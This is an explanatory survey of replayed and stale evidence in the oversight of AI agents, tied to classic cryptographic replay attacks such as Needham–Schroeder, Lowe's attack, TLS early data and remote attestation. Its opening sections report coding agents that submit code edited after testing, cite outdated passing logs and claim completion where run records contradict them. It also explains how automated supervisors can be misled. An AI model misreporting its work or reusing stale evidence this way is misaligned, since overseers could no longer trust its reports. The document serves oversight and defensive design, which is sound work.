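# Replayed and cross-session evidence in the oversight of AI agents

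## What replayed evidence is and why overseers of AI agents are exposed to it

Replayed evidence is a genuine, unaltered record that someone reuses at a time, or in a task or session, where it no longer supports the claim being made. The record might be a test log, an approval, a payment confirmation or a note in an AI system's memory.

The idea of replay comes from computer security. Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994) illustrates it with a bank transfer. Ann authorizes the transfer with a signature key that only she knows, and a machine checks the signature and moves the money. Eve, an eavesdropper, cannot produce that signature, but she can copy the signed request in transit and send it again later. The signature is still valid, so a machine that checks only signatures pays twice. Syverson takes replay in general to mean capturing a message, or part of one, and using it later.

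AI agents create new places where the old problem can occur. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools and reading what they return. Much of this work happens with nobody watching, so the overseer has to judge it from evidence. The overseer is whoever checks the work, whether a user, a reviewer, a monitoring program, an auditor or a benchmark's grader. Evidence means records that someone offers to support a claim about what the agent did or what is true.

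### How an agent leaves records behind

The language model inside an agent cannot run programs itself, so it outputs requests that the surrounding software carries out. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, describes this cycle. The model receives the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, and responds with text or a request to call a tool. The software runs the tool and returns its output, called the tool result, to the model, which then produces its next response. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. In the guide's example, a user wants the failing tests in one file fixed. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests again, sees all three pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug.

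OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the software appends each result to the model's context, the text that the model reads before every decision, and that earlier results stay there as new ones arrive. A test log from the third step is therefore still in the context, unchanged, at the sixtieth. An identifier links each result to the request that produced it, but not to the version of the files on which the command ran. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items.

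Results also survive outside the context. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to caches, message queues, recovery stores and checkpoints (saved states to which software can return an agent). The software usually saves the conversation to disk as well. The blogger rickhigh, describing Anthropic's developer kit, warns against confusing that saved conversation, which holds every tool call and result, with the separate snapshots of the agent's files. If a user rolls back the files but keeps the conversation, the agent still has test results for code that is no longer on the disk.

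Agents with persistent memory also store information in one session and read it back in later ones. A session is one continuous run with its own participants and history. A cache might carry a record into the wrong session by accident, but persistent memory is meant to carry records across sessions, so its users depend on the agent to identify which records still apply.

Overseers see only part of an agent's activity. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), a user sees the agent's result and its trajectory, which is the agent's own log of its reasoning, actions and tool outputs, and another language model typically interprets the trajectory. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes the prompt for one such automated supervisor. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor receives the task, the agent's instructions, the list of tools, the trajectory so far and the pending action. It gets no separate view of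 the world, so if a result in the trajectory is out of place, the supervisor sees the same misplaced result as the agent.

Human overseers often read less than that. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip or give up on the reasoning their agents display, and one with a deadline three hours away said, "I'm not going to read anything." Trusting the agent's closing summary instead is risky. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents and audited 61 final reports. In 40 of them, the agent claimed to have finished, and the run's record contradicted nine of those. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. An overseer who has learned that records are more reliable than summaries will therefore ask for the log.

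### A passing log for code that has since changed

Suppose an agent has to repair a function. It edits the code and runs the test suite, and all the tests pass. The log records the command, the output and an exit code of 0, which signals success. The agent then changes one more line, which breaks the function, and submits the code without running the tests again. It reports that all tests pass and attaches the log from the earlier run.

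AI agents sometimes change their code after testing it, so the test results they leave behind describe an earlier version. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 submissions that failed an independent check, from agents writing finite element code, which simulates how physical structures behave. In 15 of them, the agent had changed its program after testing and submitted the new version unchecked. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, passed its own tests on a problem about metal hardening, then altered the formula for accumulated plastic strain, and the version it submitted produced negative values. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from a setup that accepted a submission only if the agent's most recent run had ended with exit code 0, but never checked whether the submitted code was the code that had run.

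Fifteen in 249 is 6%, and weak tests were far more common (73%). Language models did the classifying, so some labels may be wrong. The count also leaves out harmless late edits, so it is a poor measure of how often agents skip the last check. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gives some idea of that rate for agents that repair software while looking at it on a screen. Of 116 attempts that edited code, the agents rechecked the relevant behaviour after the final edit in 64 and did not in 38, while 14 were unclear. On web tasks, attempts with this final check succeeded 45.8% of the time, against 5.7% for those without. This is a correlation, and hard tasks could plausibly cause both the skipped check and the failure.

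The log is authentic, meaning that it really comes from the test program, and it has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered a record since it was made. Cryptography is good at guaranteeing both properties, but an overseer can still be misled by evidence that is out of date. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) tests a protocol in which an agent that tells another agent the tests passed must attach entries from a log it cannot write to, with a mathematical proof that the entries are in that log. Of the 926 messages tested, 712 were lies, and the receiver accepted ten of them. In five, a test suite had passed and then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the pass. In the other five, the sender cited a file write that a later write had replaced. All ten proofs were valid. Ghosh had specified in advance that a proven claim means an event happened, but leaves open whether its effect still holds.

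A second limit of integrity is that it protects the entries a log contains but does not show whether any are missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway has four from the same account.

The test log lacks freshness, the property that a record was made recently enough, or in answer to the present request. For code, "recently enough" depends mostly on whether anything relevant has changed since the record was made, so a year-old log can still be fresh if nothing has, and a log from forty seconds ago is stale if the code was edited ten seconds later. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) makes this an exact test. It stores with each claim a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code's content, for every module the claim covers. The claim is fresh exactly when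 β(s) = h(s) for every such module s, where β(s) is the stored hash and h(s) is the current one.

That stored hash is an example of binding, a checkable tie between a record and the request, task, session or party it belongs to. Here the tie is to a version of the code. The log in the example lacks freshness, and because it also lacks binding, even an overseer who reads it line by line cannot see that it is stale.

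Binding a test result to a hash of the tested module alone misses changes in other modules that it relies on. Binding it to a hash of the whole repository catches those changes, but then every trivial edit voids every test result. Tiwari and colleagues hash a module together with everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. On five public repositories, their method required rechecking 7.9% to 81.9% of claims after a change, while whole-repository hashing required rechecking all of them. Hashing single modules missed 23% to 68% of the necessary rechecks.

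Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, take the blunter option of binding evidence to the exact revision of the software. A task can close only when each required claim has a passing record whose version matches the current one. In one case they describe, a review at 14:59 produced a new revision after the old one had been tested and approved, so the system voided those tests and that approval. An hour later, the system's reviewing agent looked at the new revision, found that the passing checks on display still referred to an earlier state, and stopped the process. This is a single episode at the company that employs all the authors, so it shows that such a rule can work, but not how often it does.

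A log can be authentic, intact, fresh and correctly bound, and the claim it supports can still be false. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software in stages and found that, of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed the hidden tests. In one case in *SWE-Shift* (2026), an agent deleted a colleague's addition and all 39 original tests still passed, because they did not cover it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a test command, copied from out-of-date documentation, that appeared to succeed but ran no tests. Binding ensures that the overseer is judging the right log, but someone still has to check whether the tests were any good.

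### How records go astray

A record can turn up at the wrong time, as the test log did. It can also turn up in the wrong task, as when an agent handling one customer's order receives the status of a different order. Zhi and colleagues formally define this kind of mix-up as misbinding. Or a record can reach the wrong session or user, for example when a shared server sends one person's result to someone else.

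A defence against one displacement may not stop the others. Ghosh's receiver checks which run and which customer's log a record comes from, and it accepted none of the 97 lies that used records from elsewhere. All ten of its errors involved records from the right place but the wrong time. Syverson had pointed out three decades earlier that, in protocols, a check for recency does not stop an attacker who takes a message from another exchange running at the same time, and that tying messages to one exchange does not stop someone from reusing a message within it. The test log is an example of reuse within a single session.

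Replayed evidence can come from a software fault, an outside attacker or the agent itself. Zhi and colleagues treat a faulty component and an adversary as equivalent, which is reasonable from the agent's side because it receives the same misplaced result either way. The cause matters more to whoever has to repair the system, since a patch can end a fault but an attacker will look for a way around it. If the agent itself is citing old logs, whether through carelessness or intent, a log it keeps about itself is weak protection. This is why there is interest in receipts, which are signed records of each tool call and its result, made by the software that runs the tool.

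Fabrication looks similar to replay, but it means offering a record of something that never happened, such as a test run the agent invented. Signatures and independent logs are effective against fabrication, and Ghosh's receiver accepted none of the 48 lies about invented events. They do not help in the same way against replay, because the replayed record has a real signature and a real log entry.

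Prompt injection is hostile text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. A replayed tool result need not contain hostile text, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands can miss it. The two can also combine, as when an injected instruction gets an agent to save a false note in its persistent memory and the agent reads it weeks later as something it knows.

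### Four questions for any case

Cases of replayed evidence come from fields that share little vocabulary, and four questions make them comparable:

1. Which record did someone trust?
2. Who relied on it?
3. Which binding was missing?
4. What repair did anyone make, and did they test it?

The software that accepted the finite element agents' submissions relied on the exit code of the latest run, but it did not check that the submitted code was the code that had run. To fix this, the researchers added a second agent that keeps its own tests, runs them on each new version and alone decides when to submit. All 170 trials with this second agent ended in a submission, and 16 of those submissions failed the independent check. The researchers sorted failures by type only for the original setups, so it is unknown whether any of the 16 also involved code that changed after its tests.

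## The Needham–Schroeder protocol: how nonces and named parties expose old messages

The Needham–Schroeder protocol lets two computers that share no secret agree on an encryption key, with help from a server that both trust. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) gave one version for conventional encryption and another for public-key encryption. Researchers later found that an intruder could defeat both with genuine messages, using an old message against the conventional version and a recent message from another session against the public-key version.

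Needham and Schroeder were aware of replay. They assumed an intruder who can put a computer on every communication path, and so can copy, alter, resend or invent messages. They admitted that this might seem extreme but thought it the only safe assumption. They also wanted a protocol that did not depend on a single network clock, so they used nonces instead of writing the time on each message. A nonce is a value used once, which one party sends as a challenge so that the other cannot have prepared the reply earlier.

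### The five messages

Ann (A) wants to talk to Bob (B). Each of them shares a long-term secret key with the server S: Ann's is Kas and Bob's is Kbs. The server will create a new key, Kab, for this one session. Na and Nb are nonces that Ann and Bob choose, and {X}K means X encrypted with the key K. In the notation of Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, the conventional version runs:

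1. A → S: A, B, Na
2. S → A: {Na, B, Kab, {Kab, A}Kbs}Kas
3. A → B: {Kab, A}Kbs
4. B → A: {Nb}Kab
5. A → B: {Nb − 1}Kab

Ann first tells the server, unencrypted, that she is Ann, that she wants to talk to Bob, and that her nonce is Na. The server returns a package that only Ann can open. It contains her nonce, Bob's name, the session key and a smaller package, usually called a ticket, that only Bob can open. Ann forwards the ticket to Bob in message 3, and he finds the session key and Ann's name inside. Bob then encrypts his own nonce with the session key, and Ann decrypts it, subtracts one and returns the result, encrypted with the same key. She subtracts one only to make her reply different from Bob's message. Otherwise, an intruder could send Bob's message back to him, and he might take it for Ann's answer.

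Ann's nonce, Na, proves to her that message 2 is a fresh reply to the request she has just made. Only she and the server hold Kas, and the server could not have included Na before she chose it. Without the nonce, an intruder could substitute an old message 2 about Bob and make Ann reuse an old key. Bob's name in message 2 binds the reply to the right party. Message 1 travels unencrypted, so an intruder could replace Bob's name with another before it reaches the server. If message 2 did not repeat the name, Ann would then talk to the wrong party without knowing it.

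A correct reply to Bob's nonce proves that somebody who holds Kab is answering him now. He concludes it is Ann, because the ticket names her and the server gives the key to nobody else.

### Why Bob cannot tell an old ticket from a new one

Nothing in the ticket {Kab, A}Kbs shows Bob that it is recent. Needham and Schroeder noticed that this left him worse off than Ann. Unless he remembers every key she has ever used with him, he cannot tell whether the ticket and the messages after it are recordings. Needham and Schroeder therefore added messages 4 and 5, which protect Bob against an attacker who has only recordings. Eve the eavesdropper can resend an old ticket, but Bob will choose a new nonce, and she cannot answer it without the session key inside the ticket.

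In *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, Denning and Sacco (1981) considered what happens if Eve does have the key. Suppose she records Ann's ticket on Monday, learns Monday's session key by Friday, and then sends Bob the ticket. It decrypts correctly, because the server made it, and it names Ann. Bob sends his challenge, and Eve decrypts it with the stolen key, subtracts one and replies. Bob now believes he is talking to Ann, even though her computer may be switched off.

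The record that Bob trusts is authentic and intact, like the old test log for code that has since changed, but nothing ties it to the present session. His challenge is fresh, but it tests whether the other party knows the key, not how old the key is. In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, Abadi and Needham (1994) gave the general rule that a key used recently may still be old. They found the same mistake in a protocol by Varadharajan, Allen and Black, in which a server encrypts a client's current timestamp with a session key. Varadharajan, Allen and Black reasoned that the key must therefore be fresh, but the client can conclude only that somebody used it recently.

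Protocols give each session its own key largely to limit the damage when one leaks. In this protocol, however, a single leaked session key lets Eve impersonate Ann to Bob indefinitely, and Burrows and colleagues point out that she has unlimited time to find it. Bauer, Berson and Feiertag (1983), in *A key distribution protocol using event markers*, also found the protocol open to replay. Burrows and colleagues credit them with a worse case, in which an intruder who obtains Ann's long-term key can use it to collect session keys for many other parties, and can go on using those after Ann has changed her own key.

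An optional shortcut in the 1978 design makes old tickets even harder to spot. Needham and Schroeder suggested that Ann could store tickets for people she often talks to, which saves the first two messages. Honest users would then regularly resend old tickets, so even if Bob remembered every ticket, he could not reject one just because he had seen it before.

### How a logic of belief finds the missing step

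Burrows and colleagues devised a logic, generally known as BAN logic after their initials, for working out what each party in a protocol is entitled to believe. It divides time into the present, which begins when the current session begins, and the past, which is everything before that. A statement is fresh if no message contained it before the present session. Three rules do most of the work:

- Message meaning: if P believes that only P and Q share the key K, and P receives X encrypted with K, then P believes that Q once said X.
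- Nonce verification: if P believes that X is fresh, and believes that Q once said X, then P believes that Q believes X.
- Jurisdiction: if P believes that Q is an authority on X, and believes that Q believes X, then P believes X.

By decrypting a message, the recipient learns who "once said" it but not when, which could have been years ago. Nonce verification is the only rule that lets the recipient conclude that a party now believes something it once said, and the rule requires the message to be fresh. Another rule treats a whole statement as fresh if any part of it is, so a nonce can establish the freshness of whatever the sender encrypted with it.

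The proof succeeds for Ann's side of the protocol. She shares Kas with the server, so by the message-meaning rule the server once said that Kab is a good key for Ann and Bob. The server said it together with Na, which Ann knows is fresh, so by the nonce-verification rule the server believes it now. Ann treats the server as an authority on keys, so by the jurisdiction rule she believes it too.

Bob gets only as far as the first step. He can conclude from the ticket that the server once said that Kab is a good key. He doesn't know that anything in the ticket is fresh, so he cannot apply nonce verification. Burrows and colleagues could finish the proof only by assuming that Bob believes the key is fresh. They call this assumption "dubious" and report that the protocol's designers, including Needham, who also co-invented the logic, had not realized they were making it.

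Under that assumption, each party learns from the last two messages that the other is present and has the key. Bob's nonce is enough for that, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about the ticket.

### Two ways to date a ticket

Denning and Sacco repaired the protocol by having the server put the time, T, in the ticket, which becomes {Kab, A, T}Kbs. In the repaired version, as given in the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key*, Ann's request contains only the two names. The server's reply gives her T and the session key, and she forwards the ticket to Bob as before.

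Bob compares T with his own clock and accepts the ticket if |clock − T| < Δ1 + Δ2, where Δ1 allows for clock disagreement and Δ2 for network delay. On Friday, Monday's ticket fails this test whether or not Eve has the key. Ann can check T in the same way, so she no longer needs a nonce. Denning and Sacco also pointed out that the timestamp replaces the two-step handshake, which cuts the protocol from five messages to three.

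Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT, takes this approach with one important change. Its ticket is {Ts, L, Kab, A}Kbs, where Ts is the time of issue and L is a lifetime. Ann sends it along with {A, Ta}Kab, where Ta is the current time on her clock. She can reuse the ticket until it expires, so Ta may be hours later than Ts. The ticket's timestamp limits how old the session key can be, and the second timestamp shows that someone holding the key made this request just now.

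This arrangement spares Ann from going back to the server each time she contacts Bob. Neuman and Stubblebine (1993), in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, argue that protocols offering this kind of repeated authentication need timestamps. The drawback is that a thief who obtains a session key can use it until the ticket's lifetime L ends. Kerberos sets that limit, whereas the 1978 protocol set none.

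Needham and Schroeder preferred to do without clocks, so in *Authentication Revisited* (1987) they answered Denning and Sacco by adding a second nonce from Bob. Ann now contacts Bob first, and he gives her a nonce encrypted with the key he shares with the server. She includes it in her request, and the server puts it inside the ticket. When the ticket reaches Bob, he checks that it contains the nonce he just issued. If Eve replays the ticket from Monday, it still contains the old nonce, which she cannot replace because she does not have Kbs.

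This adds two messages at the start, but Bob now gets an answer from the server to a question of his own, as Ann did from the beginning. Burrows and colleagues trace the original fault to the fact that Bob never began an exchange with the server. They add that Otway and Rees published a protocol next to the 1987 note in the same journal, and that nobody involved realized the two proposals were essentially the same.

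### Why a fresh message also needs a name

In the public-key version, each party has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a matching secret key that decrypts it. Once Ann and Bob have each other's public keys, Ka and Kb, three messages remain:

1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

The reasoning behind the protocol looks sound. Only Bob can read the first message, so when Ann gets Na back she knows that Bob has answered. Bob likewise knows that Ann has answered when he gets Nb back, because only she can read the second message.

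*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed seventeen years later that an intruder could impersonate Ann to Bob. The intruder, Eve, is a legitimate user of the network with whom Ann chooses to start a session. Ann sends Eve a nonce, encrypted with Eve's public key. Eve decrypts it, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to him as though she were Ann opening a session. Bob replies with Ann's nonce and a new one of his own, encrypted with Ann's key. Eve cannot read this reply, so she passes it on to Ann unchanged.

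Ann is waiting for a reply from Eve that contains her own nonce and a new one, and this message has the right form. She decrypts it and returns the new nonce to Eve, encrypted with Eve's key. Eve now has Bob's nonce and sends it to him, so Bob believes he has a session with Ann. If Bob is a bank that treats the two nonces as shared secrets, as earlier papers had suggested it could, Eve can quote them in a request to move £1,000 from Ann's account to her own.

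The attack used no old messages or stolen keys, and both nonces were new. Bob correctly inferred that Ann had decrypted his challenge, because only she could, but he wrongly assumed she had done so for a session with him. Eve could carry Bob's reply from one session into another because it contained nothing to show who had sent it, a flaw called misbinding in the terms introduced for AI agents.

Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to his reply, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka. If Eve forwards it, Ann finds Bob's name where she expects Eve's and stops. Lowe conjectured that this version was safe against every attack that does not exploit the encryption method itself. The following year, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe used an automatic checker to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system, and proved that if the small system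 is secure, a system of any size is too.

A year before Lowe's attack appeared, Abadi and Needham had stated the principle that a message should name any party whose identity matters to its meaning. One of their examples was a public-key protocol proposed by Denning and Sacco, who had also found the missing date in the Needham–Schroeder shared-key protocol. In the public-key protocol, Ann signs a session key and a timestamp and encrypts the result for Bob. Bob can remove the outer encryption, encrypt Ann's signed statement again for a third person, Carol, and pass himself off to Carol as Ann until the timestamp expires. This works because the statement, though fresh and signed by Ann, doesn't say that she meant the key for Bob.

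A nonce sometimes identifies a party in place of a name, and this role is easy to overlook. In the Otway–Rees protocol, Ann and Bob each encrypt a nonce together with both names and send it to the server. The server's replies contain the nonces but no names, so each party uses its nonce to work out whom the key is for. Burrows and colleagues had suggested that Bob's nonce did not need encrypting. Mao and Boyd later showed that it did, because the encryption ties the nonce to the names. Abadi and Needham accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to boldness in translating the messages into logical statements. People do this translation by hand, and a proof in BAN logic depends on it. If they give a message more meaning than its contents justify, the proof will not reveal the error.

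Woo and Lam's protocol has a related flaw. Bob sends Ann a nonce, she encrypts it with the key she shares with the server, and Bob asks the server to check her response. The server's answer contains the nonce but not Ann's name. A dishonest user can therefore open two sessions with Bob at once, one under his own name and one under Ann's, and answer Ann's challenge in his own session. When the server returns the nonce meant for Ann, Bob concludes that she is there. The nonce shows that the server's answer is recent, but not whose response the server checked. Abadi and Needham advise designers to be clear about which properties they expect a nonce to have, and to consider other ways to link messages to parties.

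The idea behind these examples is their first principle, that "every message should say what it means". A reader should be able to recover a message's full meaning from its contents, for example that "after receiving the value P, the server sends Ann the key K for talking to Bob". If the recipient has to work out part of the meaning from context, an intruder can change that part by moving the message into a different context.

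### Which replays each check stops

In 1994, Syverson classified known replay attacks by where the replayed message comes from and where it ends up. The message may come from inside or outside the current session. Replays from outside divide into interleavings, which need two sessions running at the same time, and classic replays, which do not. The message may then go back to its sender (a reflection), to a third party (a deflection to a third party), or to its intended recipient, but late (a straight replay).

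Syverson uses the attack on the conventional version of Needham–Schroeder as an example of a classic replay. The ticket comes from an earlier session and goes to Bob, its intended recipient. Lowe's attack appeared after Syverson's taxonomy, but it fits as an interleaving. When Eve forwards Bob's reply, it reaches Ann, as Bob intended, but in the wrong session. Ann therefore needed to know that the message came from Bob, since checking that it was meant for her would not have helped.

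Syverson uses the classification to show how far each defence reaches:

| Defence | Replays it can stop | Replays it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a message is recent | Classic replays | Interleavings, and reuse within a session |
| Proof that a message belongs to this session | All replays from outside the session | Reuse within a session |
| Sender's name, encrypted with the message | Reflections | Deflections to a third party, straight replays |
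| Keys that fix both sender and recipient | Reflections and deflections | Straight replays |

BAN logic is aimed at classic replays. A message from a parallel session can count as fresh if its sender produced it after the current session began, so the logic gives no general reason to reject it. Syverson illustrates this with a protocol that Burrows and colleagues had adapted from a draft by Raphael Yahalom. An intruder can open a second session with Bob while the first is running, get him to encrypt a combination of values she has chosen, and use the result to finish the first session as Ann. The attack also requires Bob's software to accept two joined nonces as one and a nonce in place of a key, which a careful implementation might refuse to do.

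Syverson did not regard the limitation as a criticism of the logic, since it marks out what one can expect to prove with it.

### Nonces, timestamps and counters

A recipient can judge whether a message is new by checking its nonce, timestamp or sequence number. Each method has a requirement that the others don't.

| Method | What it needs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | An extra round trip, with the sender available to answer, and memory of the open challenge | The reply came after the challenge |
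| Timestamp | Synchronized clocks and a trusted source of time | The message is no older than a set limit |
| Counter | Stored state at both ends that survives a restart | The recipient has not accepted this message before |

Nonces give the most direct evidence that a message is new. Bob does not need to trust anybody's clock, and he can forget the nonce once he has his answer. In remote attestation, a machine likewise signs a report on its own software together with the verifier's nonce. But a nonce requires both parties to exchange messages, and Needham and Schroeder noted that e-mail cannot depend on such an exchange because the sender may be unavailable by the time the message arrives.

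A nonce must also be hard to predict or protected. Abadi and Needham describe a computer that asks a time server for the time and uses a counter value as its nonce. If an attacker can guess that the next value will be 42, she can send the server a request containing 42, keep the signed answer, and deliver it when the computer next asks. The computer finds the nonce it expected and sets its clock back. A random nonce prevents this, as does encrypting the predictable one with a key that only the computer and the server hold.

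Timestamps avoid the round trip, but they make security depend on the clocks. Abadi and Needham require the difference between clocks to be much smaller than the permitted age of a message. If Bob's clock is slow, he may accept tickets that have expired. Li Gong had pointed out that a fast clock is dangerous too. If Ann's clock is an hour ahead, a request she signs at noon is stamped one o'clock, and an intruder who copies it can send it at one, when it will look new. Even with perfect clocks, a copy that arrives within the permitted age will be accepted. A recipient that wants to act on each request only once must therefore also remember recent requests, but it can forget them once they are too old to be accepted.

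A counter needs neither a clock nor a reply. The sender numbers its messages, and the recipient rejects any number it has already accepted. Messages can arrive out of order, so a recipient that accepted only numbers higher than the last would reject valid messages that arrived late. IPsec, a set of standards for encrypting internet traffic packet by packet, solves this with a sliding window.

Suppose the window is 64 numbers wide, a common size, and the highest number accepted so far is 1,000. The window then covers 937 to 1,000, and the recipient keeps one bit for each of these numbers to record whether that packet has arrived. Four packets now come in:

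- Packet 950 arrives for the first time. It is inside the window and unmarked, so the recipient accepts it and marks it.
- A copy of packet 950 arrives. The mark is there, so the recipient drops it.
- Packet 936 arrives. It is below the window, so the recipient drops it, even though it may be a genuine packet that was merely slow.
- Packet 1,005 arrives. The recipient accepts it and moves the window up to 942–1,005.

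The recipient checks that a packet is authentic before moving the window. Otherwise an intruder could send a forged packet with a very high sequence number and cause every genuine packet after it to fall below the window.

With 64 bits and one number, the recipient can reject duplicates from a stream of any length, but it cannot tell how old a packet is. If an intruder intercepts packet 1,006 and holds it for an hour while nothing else arrives, the recipient will accept it as the next in line. The delay hardly matters for streaming video, but it might matter a great deal for an instruction to sell shares. The sender of such an instruction would do better to add a timestamp or wait for a challenge.

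### Early data in TLS 1.3

In TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, a browser (the client) opens a connection by sending a random value, and the server replies with one of its own. The keys for the connection depend on both values. If someone resends a recording of the client's half, the server replies with a new random value, so the keys are different and the old data fails to decrypt.

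This takes a round trip before the client can send a request. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to cross the network, the client waits 100 milliseconds. TLS 1.3 lets the client skip this wait if it has connected to the server before and both have kept a shared key. The client encrypts its request with a key derived from that shared key and sends it in the first message. The standard calls this early data, or 0-RTT (zero round-trip time) data.

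The server has contributed nothing to the connection when it receives early data, so it is in much the same position as Bob with his ticket. An intruder can copy the client's first message and send it again in a new connection. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in July 2026, states, "There are no guarantees of non-replay between connections." The server still will not process the same early data twice within one connection, and an intruder cannot pass early data off as ordinary data, because the two use different keys.

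Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the request. Fetching a news page twice does no harm, but the 2018 edition of the standard gave repeated purchases and money transfers as examples of the danger. A server can reduce the risk by accepting each stored key only once, or by keeping a list of the first messages it has recently received. Both measures require the server to store state again, which is awkward for a large website whose servers are spread across continents and do not share one up-to-date list.

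Even perfect detection of copies would not entirely solve the problem, because the client may repeat a request itself. If an intruder lets the request through but blocks the server's answer, the client may assume the request was lost and send it again over a new connection. The second request is fresh, so only the application, such as a shop's ordering system, can recognize it as the same order, and it can do so only if each order has its own number.

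### What no nonce can show

If a message passes every check, Bob knows that Ann sent it a moment ago in this session and meant it for him, but she may still be lying or mistaken.

BAN logic leaves this possibility out on purpose. Burrows and colleagues assume that a party believes whatever it says when it says it, and they do not try to handle untrustworthy parties. The nonce-verification rule therefore lets P conclude only that Q believes X. To conclude X itself, P also needs the jurisdiction rule, which requires the prior assumption that Q is an authority on X. No message in the protocol provides evidence for that assumption.

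A nonce in an AI agent's test log has the same limit. If the program running the tests adds the nonce itself, the overseer knows the log is new, but not whether the tests were good.

Sometimes a recipient can check a claim against another source. Abadi and Needham observe that a Kerberos server issuing wrong timestamps could destroy the security of the whole system, but that its clients can detect the error because anyone can get the correct time from GPS. Bob has no comparable way to check the server's claim that Kab is a good key, so he has to decide whether to trust the server. Abadi and Needham ask only that designers state their reasons for relying on such trust, and they expect those reasons to rest on judgement and policy rather than logic.

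## Remote attestation: proving a machine's current state

Remote attestation gives a distant party evidence of what software a machine is running. A hospital might require it before sending patient records to a rented server, and a manufacturer might require it before giving a device the key to a confidential machine-learning model. A certificate can show who operates a machine, but not whether someone has altered its software.

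A nonce, the single-use challenge from the Needham–Schroeder protocol, prevents a machine from reusing an old signed report as proof of its current state. But that state can change at any moment, so even a report from a second ago may be out of date.

### From challenge to decision

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) set out a common vocabulary in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine whose state is in question. The verifier judges the attester's report, and the relying party uses that judgement to decide what to do. In the hospital's case, the rented server is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The verifier might be an outside service or the hospital itself.

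With an outside verifier, one exchange might run as follows:

1. The hospital gets a nonce from the verifier and sends it to the server.
2. The server signs the nonce together with measurements of its software, which are usually hashes of the code. RFC 9334 calls this signed report "evidence".
3. The hospital forwards the report to the verifier, without having to interpret it.
4. The verifier checks the nonce, and checks the signature with the help of the manufacturer's assurance that only genuine hardware holds the signing key. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values and returns its result.
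5. The hospital applies its own policy to the result, and sends the records or refuses.

Alternatively, the server can send its report directly to the verifier and keep the signed result, much as a traveller keeps a passport. It can then show the same result to many relying parties. This saves work, but each party relies on an older record, so the result needs an expiry time.

A program that an intruder has altered might report false measurements of itself, so each layer of software measures the next before starting it. For example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. Many computers keep these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To record a new measurement m, the TPM replaces the register's value R with H(R ‖ m), the hash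 of the old value joined to m. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so a program that starts later cannot erase the record of an earlier one. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs it along with the register values. The result is called a TPM quote.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. The verifier therefore also has to trust the software that supplies them.

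### Three ways to establish freshness

With synchronized clocks, the attester puts a signed timestamp in its report, and the exchange needs no extra messages. An accepted report can be out of date by roughly the maximum age the verifier allows. The attester also needs a clock it can trust. That can be a problem in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, because many TEEs have no clock of their own.

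A nonce costs an extra round trip. If the verifier sent it two seconds ago, the attester signed the report within the last two seconds. The measurements inside may be much older, since a server that started three weeks ago may be reporting hashes from that day. If the verifier trusts the attester to state how long before signing it took a measurement, it can add the two periods together:

(time since the nonce was sent) + (age of the measurement at signing) < threshold

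Epoch identifiers are a compromise between the two. A distributor periodically sends everyone a new identifier, and attesters include the latest one in their reports. Reports don't each need a round trip, only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier doesn't have to store a separate nonce for every machine. However, the window is longer. If a new identifier goes out every minute and the verifier accepts both the current identifier and the one before it, to allow for reports that arrive late, a report signed at the start of one minute remains acceptable until the end of the next. The window is then almost two minutes, plus any delay in delivering the identifiers.

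An attacker can lengthen that delay by withholding new identifiers from the verifier. The verifier will then accept a report from an earlier epoch, even though someone has since taken over the attester. Birkholz and colleagues note that a secure transport can reveal missing or out-of-order identifiers but does not stop an attacker who only delays them.

### When the state changes after signing

Suppose the hospital accepts reports up to five seconds after the verifier issues the nonce:

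| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | The verifier issues a nonce |
| 12:00:00.1 | The server signs a report that lists only approved software |
| 12:00:00.2 | An intruder replaces the program that handles patient records |
| 12:00:00.3 | The verifier approves the report |
| 12:00:00.4 | The hospital starts sending records |

The report passes every check because it correctly describes the server as it was at 12:00:00.1. A shorter threshold would not help much, since the hospital has to allow enough time for the exchange itself. Birkholz and colleagues accept that this race is always possible and aim only to make the window small enough for the relying party to tolerate.

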